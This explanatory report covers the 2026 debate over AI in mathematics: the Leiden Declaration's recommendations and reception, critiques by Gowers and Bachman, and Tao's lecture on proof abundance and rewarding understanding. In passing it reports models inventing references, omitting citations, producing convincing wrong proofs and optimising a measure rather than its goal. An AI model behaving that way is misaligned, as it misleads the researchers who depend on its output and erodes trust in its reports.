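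Gowers did not think that the models' limits would last, and expected them to improve very quickly. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* complained that other coverage had made him sound like a sceptic. He said he would be convinced that models had reached human level on a much wider range of problems if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, using a method that was hard to stumble on by accident and that came to seem natural afterwards. The cap-set problem asks how many points you can choose in a certain finite space without any three lying in a line. The 2016 proof greatly improved on the previous bounds with a method that Gowers had never considered trying, and other mathematicians rushed to find further uses for it.

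### What the autumn results changed

Some of these assessments were soon out of date. Daniel Litt wrote in May that AI's effect on his area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, was minimal so far, though he didn't expect that to last. The Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebraic geometry, was resolved two months later. Howlett (2026) reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that in early September, mathematicians used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to solve the first Millennium Prize problem in 20 years.

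The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November made Gowers's observation that the models' strongest results were examples out of date. The hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros of a function, so no single example could have proved it. The success also can't be explained by experts having neglected the problem or tried to prove the wrong answer. But proving the hypothesis doesn't by itself meet Gowers's cap-set standard, which depends on how new and natural a proof's method is, not on how famous the theorem is.

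In August Gowers also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they would already have produced a flood of results, because they work so fast. OpenAI's October release, with results on 372 open problems, looks very much like such a flood, although the model made no reported progress on most of the problems it tried.

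## June 2026: the Leiden Declaration and its recommendations

On 2 June 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. The drafting had taken eight months, so the Declaration was not a response to OpenAI's result, though many readers must have thought it was, because nearly every newspaper report mentioned the result. Michael Harris, one of the 16, wrote on his blog that none of them had known OpenAI's announcement was coming (*“there's this like massive exogenous force” haunting mathematics*).

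### Eight months of drafting

The idea came up in a Cambridge bar, where Harris was talking to Ursula Martin of Oxford and the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame. They realised they would all be at a conference at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025. Akshay Venkatesh co-organised the conference, and about 60 people from ten countries attended. They included mathematicians, philosophers, historians and social scientists, and some had worked in industry or government. Sixteen of them then formed a working group, and Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, coordinated the writing.

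The group's views on AI varied widely. Harris was a long-standing critic of the technology industry, while Johannes Schmitt belonged to the team whose ProofCouncil system had just taken part in the First Proof tests. Jim Portegies recalls in the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Jim Portegies* that he wondered whether "the difference in opinions is just too big" and whether the group should describe the situation without recommending anything. Ochigame told Scientific American, in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, that no other writing project had involved "so much debate for such a short text". The declaration is 11 pages long, and many of its recommendations are broad enough for people who disagree about AI to accept.

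The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Declaration on the day it came out. Christoph Sorger, the union's secretary general, wrote in *IMU News 137* (2026) that he didn't expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. He was most concerned about unequal access to powerful tools, and about areas of mathematics becoming fashionable simply because AI works well in them. The union's member countries have not voted on the text. Their delegates met in New York in July, but none of the 15 decisions in the union's *Resolutions of the IMU General Assembly 2026* (2026) concerns AI.

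### Five values and five threats

The working group began with five values that it thought most mathematicians shared, and matched each with a threat.

| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and explain why a result is true. | Models produce convincing but wrong proofs, and a formal version may not mean what people think it means. Referees come under growing pressure. |
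| Named authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. | Models often fail to cite the work they draw on. Developers have trained many of them by exploiting licences that nobody wrote with AI in mind, or by breaking copyright. |
| Anyone can in principle check a proof without secret knowledge or special equipment. | Universities and funders may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake. People who lack access to it, or object to the companies that control it, would lose out. |
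| Mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, before experts can assess them. |
| Mathematicians develop understanding and judgement, and choose the direction of their own research. | Companies' involvement may steer research towards questions that suit AI, and automation may cause people to lose their understanding of the field. |

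The value and the threat match least closely in the third row, where the value is about checking proofs and the threat is mostly about careers. Anyone with the right training can check the proof of the unit distance result, for example, but no outsider could use the model that found it. Ochigame's complaints about that result, in the press release that Harris posted on Silicon Reckoner, included closed access and the lack of information about methods and computing.

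The working group expected students and early-career mathematicians to suffer most from all five threats. Portegies worried that a young researcher might lose confidence and give up research if a model suddenly solved the problem they had been working on.

### What authors would have to do

Eleven of the 23 recommendations in the Leiden Declaration are for individual mathematicians. The most concrete is that every paper should have a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure", covering proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models. Even an author who only used a computer to multiply some polynomials would be expected to disclose it. Portegies argues that other researchers need to know how a result was obtained so that they can check the steps and use it properly. The declaration also recommends that referees who use AI, where the publisher allows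 it, explain how they used it.

Under the Declaration, responsibility for correctness and for complete and accurate citations remains "exclusively with the human authors". If a mathematician had published ProofCouncil's solution to Richard Schwartz's First Proof problem, which never cited the article it followed, the missing reference would be the mathematician's fault, even if they had never heard of Schwartz. Because models are known to be bad at attribution, authors are expected to look for the sources themselves, and to state in the paper if they can't trace where an idea came from.

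Authors should also give referees formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), which argues for further rules of this kind, points out that a model's formal proof often doesn't follow Mathlib's conventions, so other people can't easily build on it even if Lean accepts it.

Under the recommendation on authorship, credit and responsibility "should not be given to automated systems", so a model can't be listed as a co-author. This recommendation became the most disputed of the 11.

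The Leiden Declaration also recommends that mathematicians consider whether a small or non-proprietary AI system would do, and whether protecting the Declaration's values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". It recommends withdrawing from harmful work if necessary, which could mean giving up a project with military uses. The remaining recommendations are less demanding and include following open science principles, helping journalists assess claims, and welcoming newcomers from other fields while explaining the profession's standards to them.

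### A sample disclosure

The working group did not supply a disclosure template. An author who used a model to prove one lemma and search the literature could meet its recommendations with a disclosure like the following invented example.

> *Tool and computational resource disclosure*
>
> The author used GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) between 2 and 9 November 2026 to prove a lemma and search the literature, at a total cost of about $6. The author gave the model the statement of Lemma 4.2 and asked for a proof. The first attempt contained an error. The author checked every step of the second, found it correct and rewrote it for this paper. The proof has not been formalized. The model named no sources, but the author then searched for earlier work and found the main idea in a 1987 paper on a related problem, which Section 4 cites. The author found no earlier proof of the lemma but cannot rule one out.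 In the literature search, the model suggested 21 papers, two of which do not exist. The author read the relevant parts of the other 19 and cites eight of them. The author also used the algebra program SageMath to calculate the examples in Section 6, and the code is in a public repository. The author takes full responsibility for the correctness of the results and the completeness of the references.

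The referee knows which proof to read line by line because the author names the lemma. The sentences about the 1987 paper and the possible earlier proof take the most work, because the author has to do a search that the model did not. The Declaration doesn't explicitly require authors to report failed attempts or costs, though "computational resource" in the section's title suggests that they should give some account of how much computing they used.

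Actual disclosures can be much shorter. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay that cites the Declaration, the authors report using ChatGPT for literature searches, developing ideas, editing and criticism, and accept responsibility for the arguments and the text. Readers can't tell which ideas ChatGPT influenced, though that matters less in an essay than in a proof. The disclosure in *Mathematical Illustration* is a single sentence stating that all text and arguments are the authors' own.

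### Journals, funders and governments

Eight recommendations are for mathematical organisations and non-profit funders. A journal that followed them might require authors to describe in their own words the central arguments a model found, or to supply a formal proof where appropriate. It might also ask for outside review before submission. The working group wants new results to continue to appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. A company could still announce a theorem on its blog, but mathematicians would not treat the post as a substitute for refereeing.

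Publishers would also need to change their contracts. The Declaration recommends that nobody use an author's work as training data without consent, and that publishing agreements let authors opt out. These rules treat an author who never replies differently, as having refused if consent is required but as having agreed if authors must opt out. The Declaration leaves it to mathematical societies to draft sample licences, and a society would have to choose between the two rules.

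The working group proposes public laboratories for automated mathematics, run and financed independently of industry, to do research that costs more than a university can afford. It also recommends that funders consider the Declaration's values when they assess joint projects between academics and companies. For example, a grant panel might ask whether the company would let the researchers publish the model's failures as well as its successes. The group also recommends that mathematicians have access to a lawyer when they negotiate with a company, since the company will have one. Sorger thought legal support particularly important because he considered it unrealistic to expect every useful partnership to meet academic standards of openness.

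The four recommendations for policymakers are to strengthen authors' legal protections, regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing facilities, and consult experts instead of relying on press releases when making policy. The last has the heading "Don't believe the hype".

### What the Declaration asks of companies

The Leiden Declaration covers AI companies in a separate section, and none of its 23 recommendations is addressed to them. The section begins by stating that mathematicians, who have a role in universities and public policy, have "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making". Mathematicians edit journals, sit on grant panels and advise governments, so they can change the rules there, but they have no such position at OpenAI or Google. Those companies can train a model on published papers and announce its results without asking any mathematical society.

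The working group could therefore only appeal to the people who work with these companies. It asks that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues, including disclosure and attribution. It also says that companies must respect the freedom of employees and contributors to speak openly about corporate policies and priorities. The group sympathizes with mathematicians who have taken industry jobs or money while universities are short of funds and academic posts are insecure. It adds that many did not expect their work to end up in systems used for purposes they may find deeply troubling.

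Ochigame considered the appeal to companies the most important part of the document, because mathematicians who never meant to contribute to AI were having their work used for it without their consent. OpenAI responded in its August announcement of ten new results. According to the Leiden Declaration's *News* page, the company expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on mathematics, including signatories, but this did not commit it to any action.

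Timothy Gowers thinks mathematicians have more influence than this suggests. He notes that when mathematicians respond to a new result by pointing out what a model still can't do, companies tend to take it as a challenge. He also doubts that a company could use its money to persuade mathematicians that dull results were interesting. This kind of influence affects which problems companies try to solve, but there is less reason to think it affects how they obtain training data or whether they publish their methods.

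### Signatures and early reactions

Early headlines mentioned just over 150 supporters. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) reported more than 2,100 signatures by 11 June, and there were more than 3,000 by late July. The total reached 4,445 in late November, with about two-thirds of the signatures coming in the first eight weeks. Anyone with a researcher's ID or a verified email address can sign, and the list includes people from other fields and at least one junior software developer. The total is still large for mathematics, whose main congress in July had 3,170 participants.

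Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, gave one of the strongest statements of support. In the version published by the University of Edinburgh, he says that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding, and that mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians. He compares mathematical ideas to children, who have to grow over years, and says he does not want AI to educate his. He adds, "I am pondering my mathematical ideas without use of AI", and he avoids reading AI-generated text as far as he can. His position goes well beyond the Declaration, which doesn't ask anyone to stop using AI.

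In the press release on Silicon Reckoner, Kevin Buzzard called the declaration a well-thought-through response and said mathematicians should find the technology industry's sudden interest in mathematics remarkable. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, said AI offered fantastic possibilities as an honest research assistant, but that most of what was happening was "a total mess where science itself is under attack".

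Harris objected to how journalists described the signatories' motives. The magazine *Science* had called the Declaration a "public cry for help", and other reports used words such as fear and panic. Harris replied that at least some of the group were motivated by outrage, disgust and indignation. He thought calling the Declaration fearful was a way of neutralising it.

*Nature* endorsed the Declaration in an editorial on 18 June. An opinion article in *Undark* (2026) called for a version for biologists, with added rules such as testing AI-generated hypotheses in the laboratory. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* (2026) reports that some critics wanted mathematicians to embrace AI, while others thought the Declaration did not go far enough.

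### Gowers on credit, training data and journals

Gowers attended the Leiden conference but did not sign the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, published on 26 July, he explains that he disagreed with little of it outright but found it too confident on several points where he was unsure. He was glad that it existed.

Gowers's main doubt was about giving credit only to humans. He asks readers to imagine an AI system that reads the literature, solves many of the problems it finds there and produces formal proofs, so that nobody doubts the results. Another model explains each proof in as much detail as the reader wants. Then "there would be nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for", and Gowers isn't sure that this would be a bad thing. He admits that it would spoil a great deal of the fun, but only a tiny fraction of the world's population enjoys spending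 years on a theorem. He compares theorems to stars, most of which are not named after astronomers, and says people would perhaps get used to theorems that aren't named after mathematicians.

Gowers also gives a real example, the unit distance proof. Mathematicians did a wonderful job of explaining it, but nobody has credited a human with the solution, and he thinks nobody should. Geordie Williamson, who did sign, has the same reservation. In his comment on the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page, he fully supports several of the recommendations but calls it "already (!) unrealistic to only allow human authorship".

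A partial answer is to separate credit from responsibility, which the Declaration puts in the same sentence. In the unit distance case, there may be no human to credit with the idea, but somebody still had to vouch for the proof and supply the missing references. A model can't answer a referee's complaint months later or suffer consequences for ignoring it. The recommendation makes good sense as a rule about who is accountable for a paper, but it is much harder to defend as a claim that some human must always deserve the credit. The wording doesn't make clear which the working group meant.

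Gowers most fears the loss of mathematical culture. If a pandemic killed all mathematicians and nobody else, the literature would survive, but no one would know what to do with it, and reviving the subject would take decades. He thinks AI could have a similar effect more slowly if people no longer see any point in spending years becoming experts. The working group has much the same worry, but it wants to protect the existing system of credit as well as understanding. Gowers thinks mathematicians may have to give up some of that system to save understanding. If one person gets a model to solve a famous problem with a single prompt and another works to understand and explain the solution, he would give most of the credit to the person who explained it. He admits that a future model might be better than people at explaining too.

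He found the recommendation on training data out of date. Almost all mathematics now appears on arXiv before it reaches a journal, and he argues that once a paper is on the internet, its author can hardly ask companies not to train on it. He adds that mathematicians are delighted when other people learn from their papers, so an objection to machines doing the same must rest on something else, such as a fear of what more capable models will do. But being able to download a paper doesn't give a company permission to use it commercially, and the Declaration objects partly because companies have ignored licences and copyright. Companies also sell the results of training to millions of customers, which human readers don't usually do with what they learn.

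Gowers also declined to support the recommendation on peer-reviewed outlets, because he has long disliked the journal system. He would consider it a benefit if a flood of AI-generated papers made that system unsustainable, as long as something better kept the literature organised. Most of the Declaration's supporters disagree and want journals to survive.

### Culture, progress and unreadable proofs

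David Bachman, a professor of mathematics and computer science, makes a related criticism in his Substack post *The Leiden Declaration*. He thinks the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. For example, mathematicians normally cite the papers they use directly, but not the papers those relied on. If AI produces most new proofs, human work will move further and further back in the chain of references, even if every model cites its sources perfectly. Bachman suggests that mathematicians may have to accept this in return for faster progress.

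He also asks what mathematicians should do with a formally verified proof that is ten billion lines long, which nobody could read in a lifetime. The Declaration has no direct answer. A journal that adopted its suggestion that people describe the central arguments would have to reject such a proof unless somebody could explain it. But the suggestion is one of several that organisations "might" include in their policies, and it leaves open whether other mathematicians could rely on a theorem whose proof was rejected.

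His last complaint is that the document dwells on warfare and surveillance but mentions no benefits of AI to society. He points out that Anthropic was then resisting the US Defense Department over these uses of its model. The European Mathematical Society objected more mildly on the same point. On 5 August its executive committee announced that it would not formally endorse the Declaration, partly because it thought the discussion needed more attention to the opportunities AI might create, though it called the document a valuable contribution.

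### Enforcement

Nobody checks whether signatories follow the recommendations, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. *After Leiden*, an article by a signatory in CMS Notes (2026), the newsletter of the Canadian Mathematical Society, points out that carrying out the declaration takes work, unlike signing it. It proposes rules that the society could adopt for its own journals. Authors would declare any substantial use of AI, though not spelling corrections. Referees would have to make their own judgements and would not upload manuscripts to outside AI services. Every published result would have to be checkable without access to a company's software.

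Rules like these depend heavily on honesty. An editor can require a disclosure section but usually can't tell whether an author has left something out, and careful authors may worry that disclosing AI use will make referees think less of their work. But a written rule gives a journal grounds to act when it discovers a false statement. The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, at Carnegie Mellon University, described the recommendations as "intentionally modest", encouraging institutions to develop their own policies.

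### "Don't believe the hype" after the autumn results

Six months later, the line about hype looks worse than the rest of the document, because a policymaker who took the heading to mean that AI was not very good at mathematics would have been badly misled. Within weeks of the declaration's publication, Levent Alpöge and Claude found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI's results on 372 open problems followed in October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

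The text under the heading makes a narrower claim, that companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It advises governments to consult experts, including mathematicians. OpenAI's withdrawn claim about ten Erdős problems had shown that the incentive is real. Gowers considered hype one of the less serious threats because many people are willing to correct it in public, as Thomas Bloom did in that case. Readers also need to take less on trust when anyone can check a result, as with the Jacobian counterexample.

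A harder problem for this recommendation is that the experts often made the opposite mistake and underestimated how fast the models would improve. Buzzard, who praised the Declaration, had earlier made fun of the idea that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Mathematicians are well placed to judge whether a proof is correct and whether it matters, but governments that relied on their forecasts of AI progress would have been too complacent.

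The working group stated that its text reflected the technology as of May 2026. The first threat it listed, unreliable proofs, may have become less serious. Gowers wrote in July that the best models made things up much less often than they had a year earlier, and that he had just used Harmonic's system Aristotle to formalize a complicated paper without knowing any Lean.

### Which bodies have acted on it

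By late November four organisations were on the Declaration's list of institutional endorsements: the International Mathematical Union, the Carnegie Mellon institute, the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library. According to the Declaration's News page, the Mexican, Turkish and Norwegian mathematical societies and the Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics in Budapest also support it. The Edinburgh Mathematical Society welcomed the document, and Terence Tao called it an excellent starting point.

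None of the published endorsements announces a new rule for papers, referees or grants. The Mathlib Initiative, for instance, called the Declaration a "timely wake-up call" and a starting point for discussion. The Fields Institute in Toronto ran a series of online panels from September to November that treated the recommendations as open problems. According to the description of the series, *Engaging with the Leiden Declaration*, mathematicians still have to work out what the Declaration's principles mean for specific cases such as referee reports and co-authored papers.

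Individual authors have moved faster. In August *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) reported that hundreds of papers on arXiv disclosed the use of AI. Its authors also say that following the Declaration's principles in their research improved both their understanding of the subject and their relationships with colleagues. It is hard to know how much of this the Declaration caused, since publishers and arXiv were introducing their own rules.

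## July 2026: Tao's congress lecture and proposals to reward understanding

The International Congress of Mathematicians met in Philadelphia from 23 to 30 July 2026, a few days after Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman received one of the four Fields Medals and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI. Coda Story reports that he will work on the company's safety team and that he has written extensively about his fear that AI could wipe out humanity.

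Several of the magazine's sources said the organisers were disappointed with the turnout. More than 2,600 people had signed a petition to boycott the congress because of the war in Iran, growing authoritarianism in the United States and the risks to foreign visitors. Ila Varma of the University of Toronto, who helped start the petition, complained that AI companies were invited while most African mathematicians who tried to attend couldn't get visas. Michael Harris noticed growing resistance to any use of AI in mathematics, especially among young people.

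Terence Tao gave a public lecture, "Mathematics in the Age of AI", on 24 July and published it as an essay in August. His opinions are unusually influential. One researcher told Coda Story anonymously that "the social pressure to agree with Terry Tao is really strong".

### Setting aside what AI can do

Tao asks how mathematicians should respond to AI. The answer depends partly on what AI will be able to do, which has been the subject of most of the public debate. He writes claims about AI's future abilities as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields with some rate of success. People can fill in each "some" differently. One person may be thinking of a $10 proof of a combinatorics lemma and another of a new theory produced without any help, so they can argue about whether AI can do mathematics without disagreeing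 about any particular fact.

Tao then assumes that a reasonably strong version of the claim is true, without asking readers to believe it or want it. He does this to get to the question of what mathematicians are trying to achieve. People rarely reach that question while they are still arguing about whether AI will be capable, and they sometimes confuse that with whether they want it to be. In July he could already point to First Proof's results, but some of his listeners could still regard the assumption as a thought experiment. Few people could still see it that way by November.

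Tao compares the situation to the crisis in the foundations of mathematics at the start of the 20th century. Mathematicians had used sets for years without defining them precisely. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. After about three decades of turbulence, mathematicians had explicit axioms, which later made proof assistants possible. Tao expects a similar benefit from writing down what mathematicians value, even if AI disappoints. But Russell's contradiction forced everyone to accept that something had to change, whereas people who disagree about the purpose of mathematics can go on disagreeing indefinitely.

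### Why solving problems used to be enough

Tao lists several goals besides solving problems, including developing theories, understanding the world, training the next generation, sustaining a community and creating works of lasting beauty. In the past, progress on one of these usually brought progress on the others. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem has no obvious use, but 19th-century attempts to prove it led mathematicians to study number fields, which OpenAI's model used in May to disprove the unit distance conjecture. A department that hired someone for solving a hard problem could therefore expect new techniques and a good supervisor as well, so it didn't have to specify which of these it was hiring for.

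Goodhart's law describes how this kind of arrangement breaks down. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and his law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." University teachers have already seen an example. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?*, a recording of a panel at the congress, the physicist Janna Levin says that students now get full marks on homework by using AI and then understand nothing in a timed test. Homework marks measured understanding reasonably well only while students had to understand the material to get them.

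Tao thinks AI is especially likely to cause this problem in research, partly because of the companies' financial incentives and partly because of the technology itself. A generative model is built to produce output that looks satisfactory, which he thinks makes it unusually good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what people wanted to measure.

### Five versions of one goal

Tao tries to write down what mathematicians want from problem solving alone, to show how much they have left unsaid. His first version of the goal is to solve as many unsolved problems as possible. This was inadequate long before AI, since any mathematician with a public email address receives a steady stream of false proofs of famous conjectures. His second version therefore adds that somebody must verify the solutions.

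A proof can be verified without anyone understanding it. Tao reports that Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems already has dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it, and some of the submitters say they aren't qualified to. The third version also requires the solution to be clear enough for other mathematicians to understand.

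The fourth adds that they must accept the result and use it in their own work. Authors can encourage this by describing their false starts and how they found the idea, but they can't do it for their readers. For example, Alex Kontorovich said on the congress panel that within about a week of the unit distance disproof, people had used its ideas to settle a different problem, about the sums and products of the numbers in a set. The fifth and final version adds that the result must become part of the standard theory, in the form textbooks teach. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao points out that engineers and physicists look in textbooks, not in the latest issue of the *Annals of Mathematics*. AI companies depend on this stage too, because their models learn from centuries of textbooks and well-organised theories.

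The result is a five-stage process: generate a proof, verify it, explain it, gain acceptance for it and absorb it into the standard theory. Only the first stage was ever an explicit goal. The Jacobian counterexample completed the first three in a few days, but it was a formula anyone could check by hand.

According to Coda Story's summary of the lecture, Tao concluded that there will be little point in people solving problems, because computers will do it. He doesn't go that far in his essay, where he treats problem solving as a single case study and says that building theories is at least as important and needs its own analysis.

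### How a backlog forms

Tao expects mathematics to move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Journals, prizes, hiring criteria and the rules for deciding who proved a result first date from a time when proofs were scarce. If AI produces proofs faster than people can deal with them, backlogs will form between stages of the work.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose people in a small field produce 10 proofs a month and each of the four later stages can handle up to 12, so nothing piles up. Then AI raises the number of new proofs to 100 a month. The table gives the backlog after a year, depending on which later stages AI also speeds up to 100 a month.

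| Stages that AI speeds up | Waiting for verification | Waiting for an explanation | Waiting for acceptance | Entering the standard theory each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Generating | 1,056 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Generating and verifying | 0 | 1,056 | 0 | 12 |
| Generating, verifying and explaining | 0 | 0 | 1,056 | 12 |

In each of the last three rows, 88 proofs a month get stuck, or 1,056 a year. Speeding up another stage only moves the backlog to a later stage. The field produces ten times as many proofs as before, but its standard theory grows only 20% faster.

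The example assumes that all proofs are equally worth having, which overstates the problem. Mathematicians could pick the best 12 of the 100 and ignore the rest, since a proof that nobody wants does no harm in a queue. But finding the best 12 also takes experts' time. Tao suggests that journals could use AI to filter out submissions with missing citations, inadequate verification or incoherent writing, as they already do with plagiarism. He doesn't think AI could replace human referees.

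### Proofs that read too smoothly

Better writing by models may not be enough for the third stage. Tao expects their writing to improve considerably, but he warns that a proof can be too well written. When people write up an argument, they usually leave traces of the parts they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Readers can use these traces to see where to slow down. A model may remove them along with the typos, making every step look equally easy.

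Tao's example is a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain. He has kept a page of it that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually looked forward to reading them. But Tao was an exceptional student, and others may have given up. His experience is some evidence that readers can learn from difficulty, but weaker evidence that badly explained papers are good for most readers.

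An author could ask a model to point out the difficult steps, but the steps that are hard for a model may not be hard for people. The model's account of how it found the proof may also be incomplete, or the company that made the model may keep it secret. Tao said mathematicians used to let results speak for themselves, which worked "until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process".

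### The expert-talk rule

Tao's most concrete proposal is a rule of thumb that a result should not be published unless its authors can show convincingly that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper attribution. He would regard a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has accepted it.

Most of the AI results from the first half of 2026 could pass this test. Several mathematicians could have given an excellent talk on the unit distance disproof within days. ProofCouncil's solution to the Möbius band problem in First Proof would have failed until somebody noticed that it followed Richard Schwartz's paper. An amateur who gets a correct proof from a chatbot would have to learn the subject or find an expert to join them. The test would therefore keep some correct results out of the journals, at least for a while,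 and would be hardest on people without contacts in the profession.

The rule is harder to apply to very long proofs, some of which are much older than language models. Bessis, whose proposals are similar to Tao's, mentions three that were already hard for anyone to take in: Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem, Thomas Hales's computer proof of the Kepler conjecture, and the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the proof of their classification covers thousands of pages by about a hundred authors.

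The more sensible reading of an expert-level talk is that the speaker must be able to explain the strategy, why the list of cases is complete and what the computer checked. If the speaker had to defend every step, all three proofs would fail and mathematics would have lost some of its best-known theorems, which Tao can hardly want. Appel, Haken and Hales could give the required explanations because they had designed the computations themselves. The classification meets the standard if its parts are judged separately, since the mathematicians who proved each part could explain it, and some experts could describe how the parts fit together.

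This looser reading also allows some AI proofs that hardly anyone has read. If a model produced a million lines of Lean, a mathematician might work out the overall plan but trust the kernel's check for half of the lemmas. That would be similar to what Hales's referees were asked to accept. The rule would still exclude a proof whose plan nobody can find. In April Bessis imagined an AI company spending billions of dollars on a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians would want to use such a proof whether or not a journal had published it.

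One option is to treat proof and understanding separately. Tao's list of new projects includes Palomar, a registry of formalized proofs. Such a registry could record that a theorem is true without anyone claiming to understand why. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a readable library such as Mathlib and a collection of correct but unintelligible proofs that he calls "Mathslop".

Somebody would also have to listen to the talks. One young mathematician has suggested that journals refuse any paper whose author can't supply a video lecture explaining it, and thought this would make refereeing easier too. Tao's list includes a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks, *Mathematical Discourse*. Recorded talks are easier to arrange than live ones, but an author could read out a script that a model wrote. Questions from an expert would test the author's understanding much better,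 but would take more of the expert's time.

### Changing what earns credit

Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for the later work of explaining results, refereeing them and incorporating them into the standard theory. In a New Scientist interview quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, he said that mathematics needed a huge overhaul of its culture by the end of 2026, and added, "I wish we had more time to do this slowly."

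David Bessis had made a similar argument in April in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, describes the profession's unwritten "honor code". Under this code, the best jobs go to those who prove the hardest theorems, "definitions are worth zero points", and writing explanations counts against you. He blames G. H. Hardy, who wrote in his memoir that exposition "is work for second-rate minds".

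His main example is his own career. He considers his best work to be two definitions in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. He used one of them in another paper to solve a well-known conjecture, which permanently raised his standing. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

Bessis thinks the honour code worked for a long time because theorems and new concepts usually came together. A hard conjecture was nearly impossible to solve without a new concept, so a solution was good evidence that its author had invented one. Committees could therefore encourage new concepts by rewarding theorems, which are easy to recognise. AI breaks this link because it can solve problems by connecting ideas already in the literature, and it can learn from millions of papers, while a mathematician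 reads a few hundred in a career.

He also shows how the code affects people who come second. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for finding the densest packings of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, and a group of mathematicians had been working for years to formalize the proofs in Lean. A startup called Math Inc used some of their insights, stopped communicating and then announced that it had finished. Its 200,000 lines of Lean were correct but not organised in a way that others could build on. Somebody needed to tidy them up, but there was little reward for doing so because the credit for the first formalization had already been taken. William Thurston said something similar had happened to foliations after he proved theorems too quickly. If Tao's later stages earned as much credit as the first, somebody would have had a reason to keep working after the first result.

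Bessis wants mathematicians to say publicly that theorems were never the point, though he admits that this now sounds like an excuse. He then wants them to rethink how they evaluate one another. He also proposes a scale of mathematical automation, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars, on which experts would rate AI systems for concepts and intelligibility as well as for solved problems. The scale might improve headlines about AI, but it wouldn't help hiring committees evaluate mathematicians.

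A mathematics professor who commented on the post didn't recognise the honour code. The professor said the mathematicians they know care more about what a colleague brings to the community, and thought that AI threatens researchers at elite universities most. Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard whom Bessis quotes, fears instead that research mathematics may not survive as a profession outside elite universities. Both could be right, since elite departments depend more on famous theorems but can raise money more easily.

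In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026) goes further and proposes redefining the word "mathematician". Andrew Ng is a doctoral student in Bonn, not the AI entrepreneur of the same name. He opposes the use of language models because of their environmental cost and the behaviour of AI companies, but asks what mathematicians should do if neither were a problem. Following Thurston, he would define a mathematician as someone who works on human understanding of mathematics, and would change how people get credit to match. He also wants mathematicians to explain the new definition to governments and the public, who pay for most of the work. Under this definition, writing a good textbook would count as doing a great deal of mathematics, but entering a prompt and posting the proof unread would not count at all.

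These proposals all assume that understanding is the main goal of mathematics. Not everyone agrees, and the disagreement became much more public in September.

### Young mathematicians and their first problems

In *Mathematics and AI*, Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) explains why the present system is most dangerous for people at the start of their careers. Goldberg, who works at Oxford on the border between mathematics and computer science, says she didn't believe that AI could solve major problems until she saw it do so at the end of July. Since then, AI has solved problems that she had tried and failed to solve, each with a single prompt.

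Professors with permanent jobs can go on working towards understanding, or switch to prompting AI models if they prefer. Doctoral students need a problem that takes about four years, and universities judge them by whether they solved it. Goldberg argues that next month's model may solve any such problem in minutes, while the problems AI can't solve will probably take people decades. She expects AI solutions to dominate for about 20 years. If young people leave during that time, nobody will be left to supply the new ideas that mathematics needs afterwards.

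The estimate of 20 years is a guess, and so is her belief that AI will never be able to introduce the key ideas itself. But her argument about students depends only on models being good at thesis-sized problems, and Timothy Gowers's experiment in May had already suggested that they were.

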